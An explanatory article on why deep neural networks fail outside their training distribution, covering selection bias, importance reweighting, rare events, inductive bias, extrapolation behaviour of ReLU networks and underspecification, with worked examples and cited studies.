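# Why deep networks fail outside their training data: selection bias, rare events and out-of-distribution generalisation

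## How a network learns from examples, and what biased or sparse data does to it

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a collection of examples. Such networks are used to read X-rays, forecast the weather, steer cars and produce text. They can be very accurate on cases like those in the examples and much worse on cases unlike them. Researchers call a case out of distribution (OOD) when it is absent from the network's training data, or very unlikely given the process that produced those data. Failures on such cases are common because of two ordinary features of datasets. Some cases were more likely than others to enter the data, which statisticians call selection bias, and some situations are so rare that hardly any examples of them exist.

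### Fitting a function to examples

Suppose a hospital wants a program that estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. The input, x, is the image, stored as a long list of brightness values. The output, y, is "ill" or "well". Nobody has a formula connecting the two, but the hospital has old X-rays with diagnoses attached. A network is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters (often called weights). It multiplies the inputs by these numbers, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple function whose graph bends, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and repeats this through many layers. With that particular function, the result is a surface of flat facets joined at creases, and enough facets can approximate practically any function.

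To fill in the blanks, the developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. The computer then works out the average loss over the n training examples,

average loss = (1/n) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where h is the network's current function and L the loss, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Repeating this step a great many times is gradient descent. The general policy of picking the function with the lowest average loss on the training examples goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), "risk" being the statistician's word for expected loss.

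This procedure uses only the training cases. Applying its results to next year's patients relies on the assumption that training and future cases are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. The formal justifications for ERM depend on this assumption, as *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) stresses before trying to do without it. If the assumption holds, the average loss on the training sample estimates the average loss on future cases, much as a poll of randomly chosen voters estimates an election result. Ten X-rays of one patient provide less evidence than one X-ray from each of ten patients, because they are not independent.

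Developers check the result on held-out data, examples they set aside before training. They need this check because a network often has more parameters than examples and could in principle reproduce every training answer while giving nonsense elsewhere. Very large networks usually do not, which was the big empirical surprise of the 2010s according to the essay *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*. A good held-out score shows that the average loss is low, within sampling error, on fresh cases from the distribution that produced the held-out set. It does not show how the network will do on a different distribution, and because it is an average, it can hide a subgroup on which the network does badly. Beery (2024) notes in *Out-of-distribution generalization*, a lecture at MIT, that several solutions can do equally well within the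 training distribution but behave differently outside it. A held-out score from the training distribution cannot show which of these solutions the network has learned.

### Ways in which the distribution can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a network is later used on. The distribution can be split into the mix of inputs, p(x), and the probability of each answer given an input, p(y|x), which can change separately. Amos Storkey classifies shifts this way in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues.

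In covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes. Storkey's example is a smoking ban, which changes how much people smoke but not the cancer risk at a given level of smoking. A model that has p(y|x) right does not need correcting. In prior probability shift, each answer becomes more or less common, but the cases belonging to it look the same as before. If spam grows from a tenth of all email to half, a borderline message is more likely to be spam than before, so p(y|x) changes even though spam messages look the same. Measurement can also change, as when a company fits pattern-recognition software to one camera and sells it for use with another.

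### Selection bias

Some shifts are already present when training begins, because of how the data came together. Let S equal 1 if a case enters the data and 0 if it does not. A network trained on the collected cases estimates p(y|x, S=1), the chance of an answer among *collected* cases with input x, whereas its users want p(y|x). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(y|x, S=1) = p(y|x) · r(x, y), where r(x, y) stands for the fraction P(S=1|x, y) / P(S=1|x).

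The fraction is the probability that a case with this input and this answer enters the data, divided by the probability that a case with this input enters, whatever its answer. When the fraction equals 1, the collected cases give the true probability of this answer for this input.

It equals 1 when selection depends only on the inputs. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, mentions wildlife records, which are more plentiful for regions that are easy to reach. If ease of access is among the inputs and has no further connection with whether the animal is there, the result is only covariate shift. The data then contain too many examples of some places and too few of others, but the answers are correct throughout.

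Selection on answers is more damaging. Matthias Hein, in another chapter of the 2009 collection, gives the example of an income questionnaire that richer people are less likely to return, so any prediction based on the replies is too low. Storkey adds the example of sensors that tend to break in the conditions that would have produced extreme readings. Selection can also act on inputs and answers together. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it accepted them. If the loan officer relied partly on the application form and partly on an impression from the interview that was never recorded, then acceptance depends on the recorded inputs and also, through that impression, on repayment itself.

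A small calculation illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that 20% of people with a certain symptom have a certain disease, and that half of those with the disease enter the hospital's records, compared with a tenth of those without it, because people with the disease feel worse and are more likely to come in.

| People with the symptom | Ill | Well | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the population | 200 | 800 | 20% |
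| In the records | 100 | 80 | 56% |

The formula gives the same answer, 0.20 × 0.50 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56. Only the five-to-one ratio between the two rates matters, so the share would still be 56% if 5% of the ill and 1% of the well had come in. A larger dataset does not help, because ten million records from hospitals with the same pattern of selection would only give the 56% more precisely, and a held-out set from those records would show about the same share. In *Sample Selection Bias Correction*, Rostamizadeh, Cortes and colleagues motivate their work with a similar case, a disease classifier trained on people who volunteered for testing and were probably already at risk.

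Hein shows that if the ratio is known and is the same for every input, one can correct for it by changing only the threshold for calling a patient ill. With a ratio of five, a true chance of one half appears in the records as five sixths, or about 83%, so the program should answer "ill" only when the recorded chance exceeds that. A program that keeps the usual threshold of 50% would classify everybody with the symptom as ill, although four in five of them are well.

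Usually nobody knows the ratio. Where selection depends on inputs and answers in some unknown way, Zadrozny concludes that one cannot hope to learn the right mapping unless the variables that governed selection are available for every case, including the excluded ones. Sahoo and colleagues offer a partial solution. They assume a limit Γ (gamma) on how far the fraction in the formula can stray from 1 in either direction, and then train for the worst distribution that the limit permits. In the hospital example, the fraction is about 2.8 for the ill, so Γ must be at least 2.8. With that limit, a recorded share of 56% is compatible with any true share from 20% to 84%. The true value, 20%, is at the very edge of this range, but the range is too wide to be of much use to a doctor.

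### Reweighting the examples, and where it breaks down

For selection on inputs there is a classical correction. Give each training example the weight

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x),

the probability density of its input in use divided by the density of that input in training. An input twice as common in use as in the data counts double. The method works because averaging w(x) times the loss over the training distribution cancels p_train(x) and leaves the average loss over the test distribution. The idea has a forerunner in econometrics. James Heckman showed in 1979 that an estimate of each observation's probability of selection can serve to correct a model, though the procedure applied only to linear regression. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that, with enough data, the density ratio is the best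 choice of weight when the model is too simple to express the true function. When the model can express it, equal weights are best.

A straight line cannot fit a whole curve, so it helps to fit the line well where the test cases lie. A function flexible enough to follow the whole curve benefits less from this, which is related to why weighting often loses its effect in large networks.

Zadrozny writes the same weight as P(S=1)/P(S=1|x) and argues that it matters even more for testing than for training, because a test score is an average over all inputs and is therefore always affected by a skewed mix. Zadrozny demonstrated the correction on records of charity donors, grouped into eight income levels, whose average gift was 15.62. Donors from the lower four levels were kept with probability 0.3 and those from the upper four with probability 0.9, and this selection was repeated 1,000 times.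 The plain average of the kept gifts was consistently too high. With weights of 2 for the lower levels and two thirds for the upper ones, the averages centred on 15.62 again, with slightly more scatter.

That scatter grows as overlap weakens. Overlap means that every kind of input met in use also had some chance of appearing in training. Suppose only ten of 1,000 training examples come from a region that will supply half of all cases in use. Each of the ten then gets a weight of 50, and each of the others a weight of about 0.5. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is about 40 here. *FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on training with small and unbalanced datasets, relates this formula to a correction from survey sampling in the 1960s. The weighted average is correct on average across many datasets, but the estimate from any single dataset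 of 1,000 is about as variable as one from 40 examples, and one mislabelled X-ray among the ten can distort it badly.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, built a two-dimensional problem in which importance weighting fails badly. They drew training points from a distribution whose spread was 0.3 times that of the target and gave the learner the exact weights. After 5,000 examples the error was still close to 50%. With a spread of 0.75 times the target's, the same method learned quickly. In theory, the variance of the weights is infinite when the ratio is below about 0.71, and a few extreme training points that entered the sample by chance then outweigh all the others. Capping the weights is the usual remedy, but Cortes and colleagues warn that it does not always help. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026),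 which uses a network to estimate the weights, gives a mathematical argument for penalising large ones during training.

Overlap is scarcer when inputs have many features. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, worked out a case in which d independent, bell-shaped features each shift by λ standard deviations. The effective share of the sample is then exp(−dλ²). For a shift of half a standard deviation, that is 78% with one feature and 8% with ten. With forty features it is less than one in 20,000, so a million examples have an effective size of about 45. In their simulation the answer depended only on the first feature, but the error of decision trees trained on a million examples with exact weights still rose as they added irrelevant features. Real pixels are far from independent, so the formula doesn't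 apply directly to X-rays, but adding features can still never raise the effective sample size. Dropping features before weighting helped on the ten real datasets that Maia Polo and Vicente tried, often by a large margin, but it risks discarding information that the prediction needs.

Where there is no overlap, p_train(x) is zero and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. In practice no error message appears, because the uncovered region contributes no examples to the weighted sum. The developer gets a respectable figure that describes only the covered region. Hein concludes that useful predictions in the uncovered region are impossible without further assumptions about how the training and test data arose.

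### Why training neglects rare events

Even without selection bias, a random sample contains few examples of rare situations, and minimising average loss puts little weight on them. If a situation makes up 1 in 10,000 cases, a network that fails on it every time loses only 0.01 percentage points of average accuracy, say from 99.00% to 98.99%. On a random test set of 10,000 cases, the sampling error of a score near 99% is about 0.1 points, ten times as large as that drop, and there is a 37% chance that the set contains no instance of the situation.

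The same arithmetic applies when training adjusts the network's parameters. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer. If the network gives the rare case a probability of 1%, that case adds about 0.0005 to the average loss. Raising the probability on ordinary cases from 90% to 99% lowers the average loss by about 0.095, some 200 times as much, although for many purposes the ordinary answers were already good enough. Storkey describes this effect in classifiers whose common and rare classes share parameters, where small improvements on the common classes outweigh the fit to the rare ones. A large network may still have room to fit both, and once the common cases are nearly perfect, the rare ones make up more of the remaining loss. But their effect on training is still weak, and the average loss hardly depends on whether the network fits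 a handful of rare examples by learning a general rule or by memorising them.

Developers often respond by discarding common cases or repeating rare ones. This deliberately selects examples by their answers, so the formula above applies, and the network will overstate the chance of the rare class unless someone corrects its output afterwards. Some developers leave out the correction on purpose because missing an emergency is worse than raising a false alarm.

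### What a run without failures establishes

A related problem arises when a system has not yet failed in testing. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p shows that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* considers a hospital that moved 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and saw no cardiac arrests. By the rule, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

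Lowering the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. That bound applies only to the average failure rate over the mix of cases from which the trials were drawn. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 cases turns up about three times in 30,000 random trials. If the network succeeds all three times, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is still 63% (so few trials require the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

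Some statisticians object to the rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people later use them as estimates in making decisions, and that it is better to be candid and use everything one knows about the risk. This is sensible advice for an operation that resembles a hundred older ones, but it is harder to follow for a network. The obvious source of prior knowledge would be the record of doctors or drivers, and a network's failures on unfamiliar inputs need not resemble theirs.

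### Rare, similar or absent altogether

"Not enough data" can mean three different problems, which need different remedies. In the first, a situation is rare but present in the data, like an unusual fracture with twenty images in the archive. Overlap exists, so the weights are large but finite, and collecting or repeating examples can help. In the second, the situation is absent but similar to something present, like pneumonia on an X-ray from a scanner that none of the training hospitals owned. The weight for such an image is undefined, but what the network learned from other scanners may well carry over. In the third, the situation is absent altogether, like a lung disease that did not exist when the hospitals collected their images. Reweighting old X-rays cannot produce an example of the disease, and the network will still return an answer when it is given one.

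The boundaries between these cases are less firm than they look. No two X-rays match pixel for pixel, so strictly speaking nearly every new image is absent from the training data, and all useful prediction depends on some kind of similarity. It is hard to specify which kind. A new scanner may change every pixel slightly without affecting a radiologist's diagnosis, while a small shadow that changes the diagnosis alters only a few pixels. Many functions fit the training images equally well but treat such differences in opposite ways. Which one training produces depends on the method's inductive bias, its built-in preference among functions that fit the data equally well.

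## What networks do where they have no data

Inductive bias is easiest to study in problems where the right answer is obvious even where there is no training data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a network that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. By accident, the top-left pixel of every training image is red. The network is then given a photograph where that pixel is yellow. No engineer would expect this to cause trouble, but the training data doesn't rule it out. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The developer wants the network to learn the function x. Another candidate is x XOR y, which equals 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Both functions fit the training images, where y is always 0, but they give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow.

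| Image | Answer of x | Answer of x XOR y |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | dog | cat |

The two functions agree on every training image and every held-out image, since all of these images have a red corner. They are about equally easy for a network to represent.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle in 1946 with an invented colour. Something is "grue" if it is green until a certain date, which Aaronson and colleagues set at 1 January 2030, and blue thereafter. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Goodman argued that "grue" seems needlessly complicated only because of our vocabulary. People who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) would have to define "green" as grue until 2030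 and bleen thereafter, and would find "green" the contrived word. Similarly, one could set up a network's parameters so that x XOR y is easy to express and x is hard. The preference for x has to come from the architecture and the training method, because the data do not contain it.

### How much overlap a guarantee needs

Anselm Blumer and colleagues worked out in 1989 how many examples are enough when training and use share one distribution. Up to a constant factor, the number is

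(d/ε) · log(1/(δε)).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every function in the class that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε in use. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers.

Aaronson and colleagues extend this to two different distributions by means of a ratio ρ (rho), which they take from earlier work on domain adaptation. Consider every event E that has a probability of at least ε in use. Then

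ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P_train(E) / P_use(E) among those events.

The extension takes one step. If a function errs on at least a share ε of the cases in use, its errors form an event of this kind, so they have a probability of at least ρε in training. Putting ρε in place of ε in the classical formula gives

(d/(ρε)) · log(1/(δρε)),

which grows as 1/ρ, apart from the logarithm.

Suppose a network errs on images from one make of scanner, which supplies 1% of the images in use but only 0.01% of those in training. The ratio for this event is 0.01, so ρ(0.01) is 0.01, or lower if another event has a smaller ratio. The bound then requires at least 100 times as many examples as it would without a shift. With δ at 5%, the logarithm raises this to about 160 times. That many examples are enough for *any* function that fits them, but a network with a helpful inductive bias may need far fewer.

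The formula fails for the yellow pixel. "The corner is yellow" has probability 0 in training and 1 in use, so ρ is 0 and no number of examples is enough. Aaronson and colleagues concede that most cases of practical interest are like this. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes missing coverage as typical of high-dimensional problems.

Their solution is to restrict the functions the learner considers. Call a function k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n input features. If the true function is k-sparse and the learner considers only k-sparse functions, then about (d + k log n)/ε examples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is now the VC dimension of functions of k features. The k log n term accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter, and it grows slowly with n: for k = 10, going from a thousand features to a million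 raises it from 69 to 138. The guarantee holds for every distribution in use that matches the training distribution on the features that the true function or the learned function depends on. All other features may change in any way. Grue is a function of two features, the kind of stone and the date, while green depends only on the kind of stone, so a limit of k = 1 excludes grue.

The theorem depends mainly on its condition on the *learned* function. If the limit is k = 2, x XOR y is a permitted function that fits all the data, and it uses the pixel. The theorem guarantees nothing about yellow-cornered images in that case, because the pixel's distribution has changed. It therefore explains why a network that ignores the pixel will cope with yellow corners, but it doesn't show that gradient descent produces such a network. Real networks tend towards simple functions, but a simple function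 can be a shortcut, as with the bird photographs in the Waterbirds dataset. Recognising cats also takes pixels from all over the image, so sparsity in pixels describes the task poorly. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a second version for functions of a few weighted sums of the inputs, which is closer to what a network's first layer computes. In this version, the number of examples needed for networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero, grows roughly in proportion to n instead of its logarithm. The paper leaves open how to find the relevant sums.

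Aaronson and colleagues also ran a small test on United States census data, using a linear classifier instead of a deep network. The classifier learned from data on 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a penalty controlled how many of 711 columns it used. When it used about 702 columns instead of about 101, its score on Texans fell from 86.8% to 77.3%, although its score on held-out Californians rose slightly. They present this only as an association, because they compared the two states one column at a time, whereas the theorem concerns all the relevant columns jointly.

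An older line of theory, begun by Shai Ben-David and others in 2006, measures the distance between the two distributions as wholes. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of lecture slides, gives one such bound. Apart from constants, the error in use is at most the sum of

- the lowest training error that any function in the class achieves,
- a sampling term that shrinks as the examples accumulate,
- the average difference between the right answers in training and in use,
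- the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event.

For the red pixel, that last distance is 1, so the bound permits an error of 100%. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010) uses a narrower distance, which counts only differences that the functions in the class can detect. Developers can estimate this distance from unlabelled inputs. But any class that can test the colour of one pixel still separates the two sets of photographs perfectly, and Aaronson and colleagues object that bounds of this type become useless exactly where generalisation looks easy.

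Some such assumption is unavoidable, however. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues considered three assumptions for a learner that has labelled training data and unlabelled data from the place of use: that the two input distributions are close, that some function in the class does well on both, and that the right answer for each input stays the same, which is called covariate shift. No algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions. Ben-David and Urner later showed, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that even under very strong assumptions the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, though most of those samples can be unlabelled. The results of Aaronson and colleagues are consistent with this, since they still require closeness in the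 respects that matter, and a developer usually cannot check which those are.

### Continuing in a straight line

These theorems concern whole classes of functions. For functions of a few numbers, there is also a fairly complete account of what gradient descent does beyond its data. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, fitted to y = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, each hidden unit computes max(0, wx + b), which bends the graph at a single point. Training places the bends where the data curve. Beyond the last bend, every unit is either off or growing at a constant rate, so the network's output is a straight line. At x = 1 the parabola has a slope of 2. A network that continues along that slope gives 1 + 2·(3 − 1) = 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9. The gap between the parabola and this line is (x − 1)², so at x = 10 the network gives 19 instead of 100.

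Along any direction, a ReLU network has finitely many bends, so its output must eventually follow a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that in practice this happens almost as soon as the data end. They trained networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Their proof covers an idealised two-layer network of infinite width that learns in infinitely small steps. The slope of this network's output approaches a constant at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

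More data from the same interval do not change this. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² between −3 and 3 with networks of twelve units. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error inside the interval by a factor of about eight, but the number of bends in use only rose from ten to twelve. The extra points improved the placement of the bends, which all stayed inside the interval. Smoother units do not solve the problem either. With sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, the output flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, the output grew in a straight line on both sides. At a distance of 200 from zero, it was between 1,100 and 1,200, while the correct value is 40,000.

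A straight-line continuation is correct when the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, the errors outside the data were much larger. A constant input poses the same problem as the red pixel, because the network has no evidence about the slope along an input that never varied. Xu and colleagues compare this to training on photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

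Their work also suggests building the non-linear part of the problem into the architecture. For example, the length of the shortest route to a town is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the shortest distance to the neighbour plus the length of the last road. A network that already takes the minimum only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Networks designed this way predicted well on road maps (mathematically, graphs) that were larger and had longer roads than any in training. However, someone had to know that the problem called for a minimum. The training score may not reveal an unhelpful choice, because a network built that way can also fit the training range well.

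### Drifting towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks that take images or text. They found that as inputs became less like the training data, outputs drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the single answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the network gave it for every input. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training data. For a network that predicts a number under squared error, it is the average of the training targets.

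The pattern held across eight datasets, with shifts that included added noise and sketches in place of photographs. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a small second model to distinguish those inputs from the training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the main network's outputs came to the constant. Some of the networks predicted a variance along with a mean, and the variance grew as the inputs became less familiar, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

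Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the weights. After training, each layer responds strongly to only a few directions, which are combinations of features that the training images share. The features of an unfamiliar image lie largely outside those directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives small numbers, and the signal fades further with each layer. This leaves the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to cause an error, and they say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

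The loss determines whether the constant is a safe answer. In one experiment with ten kinds of object, a correct label scored 1 point, a wrong one −4, and declining to answer 0. The average reward was 0.1 · 1 − 0.9 · 4 = −3.5 for each label and 0 for declining, so a network that learned to predict these rewards declined more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the object, almost never declined. For a rare disease the constant is far from cautious, although Kang and colleagues call it the most cautious prediction. If 1% of the training X-rays show the disease, a network that drifts to the constant because an image is strange reports a 99% chance that the patient does not have it. The constant also reflects any selection bias in the training data. In a comparable way, some AI weather models' forecasts of extreme storms drift towards strengths seen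 in training.

The straight-line and constant findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of departure from the training data. Xu and colleagues studied inputs that grow while keeping the same direction. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying every input by ten multiplies the output by ten. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the pattern of the input and left its size about the same, as happens with photographs, whose brightness values have a maximum. Many image networks also rescale the signal between layers, which limits growth. Rocha and colleagues accept both findings and restrict the straight-line claim to networks that predict an unbounded number without such rescaling. They add that a plausible constant may be the more dangerous failure, since people are more likely to notice a wildly growing output.

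Far from its training data, a classifier may be either unsure or very confident. It converts its internal scores into probabilities, and if one score grows faster than the others as the input moves along a straight line, the corresponding probability approaches 100%. Matthias Hein and two co-authors proved in 2019 that this can make ReLU classifiers arbitrarily confident far from their data. Low confidence is therefore useful evidence that an input is unfamiliar, but unfamiliar inputs can also receive high confidence.

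### Equal scores, different networks

Many of the shifts that matter in practice are milder, such as a new camera or a blurred picture, and a network's performance under them can depend on arbitrary details of its training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a simulated epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Cases initially grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.1 per day both when β is 0.2 and D is 10 and when β is 0.6 and D is 2. But by the model's equations, about 15% of the population is ill at the peak of the first epidemic and about 1.5% at the peak of the second. A computer fitting the early data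 will return one pair or another depending on where its search began.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. To test whether this happens in deep learning, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from 300 million other images. These copies differed only in the last stage of training. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs with artificial damage at its highest setting, and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation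 between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary images. On pixelated images, the ResNets' scores varied more than twenty times as much, and a copy's score on ordinary images barely helped to predict its score on damaged ones. The copies differed even more in their individual answers than in their average scores. Two ResNets disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

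The same thing happened when D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that was absent from training. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but one was clearly more trustworthy than the other on the new one. The new camera's sample had only 287 images, but a statistical test indicated that its small size did not explain the extra variation.

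D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the wrong function scores better on the training data. Doctors often draw ink marks around moles that they think are cancerous, so a network that uses the ink scores better in training, and one would expect every copy to learn to use it. With underspecification, a sound function would score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. This explains only part of the failure on pixelated images. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet's accuracy by 56 points, while the copies differed by only two or three, so even the best copy classified these images poorly. Most of the loss was common to all fifty copies and must come from something they shared, such as the data or the architecture. However, changing the seed explores only a small part of the functions that fit the training data, which is why D'Amour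 and colleagues describe their method as conservative.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some inputs will always cause misgeneralisation, however large models and datasets become, because far more functions fit a finite dataset than are right everywhere. That may be so, but the number of such functions does not show how often training picks a bad one. Finite data left BiT underspecified too, yet it scored twice as high as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) recommend that developers write down what a model must do beyond scoring well on held-out data, and test each requirement separately.

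### Whether only exact rules generalise

In *Exactness at Inference* (September 2026), Rocha and colleagues give a much broader explanation. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that produced the data. This means that the representation's parts and operations map onto those of the mechanism, so the two agree by construction on every admissible input. If the data follow y = x², the formula x² meets this condition, but a chain of short straight lines fitted closely to the parabola does not, however small its error, because it matches the curve only where there was data nearby.

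The best evidence for the criterion is that networks succeed and fail where it predicts. The function |x| consists of two straight pieces, which a ReLU network can represent exactly, and a network trained on an interval around zero continues it almost without error. Too little data or poor training in general would not be expected to produce such different results for |x| and the parabola. The training data must also cover all of a function's corners, however. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not produce the other forty-seven. In another experiment the target was 1/r², where r is the distance from a centre. A network with rotational symmetry built in was as accurate at angles it had never seen as at familiar ones. At unfamiliar distances, where it relied on the part fitted to the data, its error was about a hundred times as large, and twice that of an ordinary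 network.

One experiment uses the function sin(r²). The training points lay at distances r between 1 and 2.2, and the test points between 2.2 and 4. A search through possible formulas found the right one, which shows that the function repeats whenever r² increases by 2π, or about 6.28. At r = 3, for example, r² is 9, and 9 − 6.28 = 2.72, which lies within the range of r² covered in training (1 to 4.84). The training data therefore contain the answer for r = 3, as they did for 56.3% of the test points. On those points, six networks made large errors, yet their predictions were far closer to one another than those errors justified. A detector that flagged points by their distance from the training data did no better, because the points whose answers the data contained were on average farther away than the others.

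However, Rocha and colleagues had supplied the search with a sine function. When they removed it, the search selected a wrong formula that still clearly outperformed the alternatives, and only the size of the remaining error revealed the mistake. They acknowledge that finding the best formula is computationally hard in general, and that such searches still miss a substantial fraction of known equations in benchmark tests. It is also doubtful that a compact formula exists for many tasks, such as recognising a cat, for which nobody has found one.

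An older argument about what counts as extrapolation is a serious test of the criterion. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the usual geometric definition, which is based on the convex hull of the data. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like a rubber band around pins on a board. A prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and one outside it is extrapolation. This works well for the parabola, where the hull is the interval from −1 to 1 and the errors start at its edge. In many dimensions, however, almost all the volume is near the edge. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of it lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. According to a theorem cited in the paper, a new random point from a d-dimensional ball is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number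 of data points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which for 100 dimensions is about 11 trillion.

The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network's internal features for ImageNet pictures to measure how many test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 of the 512 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Natural images may occupy only a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixels, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the hull depends on the smallest *flat* space that contains the surface. They conclude that practically every prediction of a modern network is an extrapolation. Many of these predictions are excellent, so being outside the hull cannot reliably indicate that a network will fail.

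*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even without any shift, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) that the hull test becomes useless once there are more dimensions than observations. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that test images lie outside the hull, even with 64 features, but not far outside it. That qualification matters because a yes-or-no test does not distinguish a point just outside the hull from x = 10 on the parabola.

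If extrapolation means leaving the hull, then networks without an exact representation of a cat extrapolate successfully all the time, and the claim that only exact representations generalise is false as most readers would understand it. Rocha and colleagues, however, use "outside" to mean outside the training distribution, and an ordinary test photograph is not outside it. They also state that their criterion is not about accuracy, and that a high score under one particular shift would not refute it. This makes the criterion harder to refute but less informative. BiT got 52% of ObjectNet right and ResNet-50 got 26%. Neither has an exact representation, so the criterion puts them in the same class, although the difference matters a lot to anyone choosing between them. The argument is convincing for laws such as x² or 1/r², where predictions go arbitrarily far from the data and errors grow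 with distance. It is much weaker for object recognition, where being approximately right under a moderate shift is often enough.

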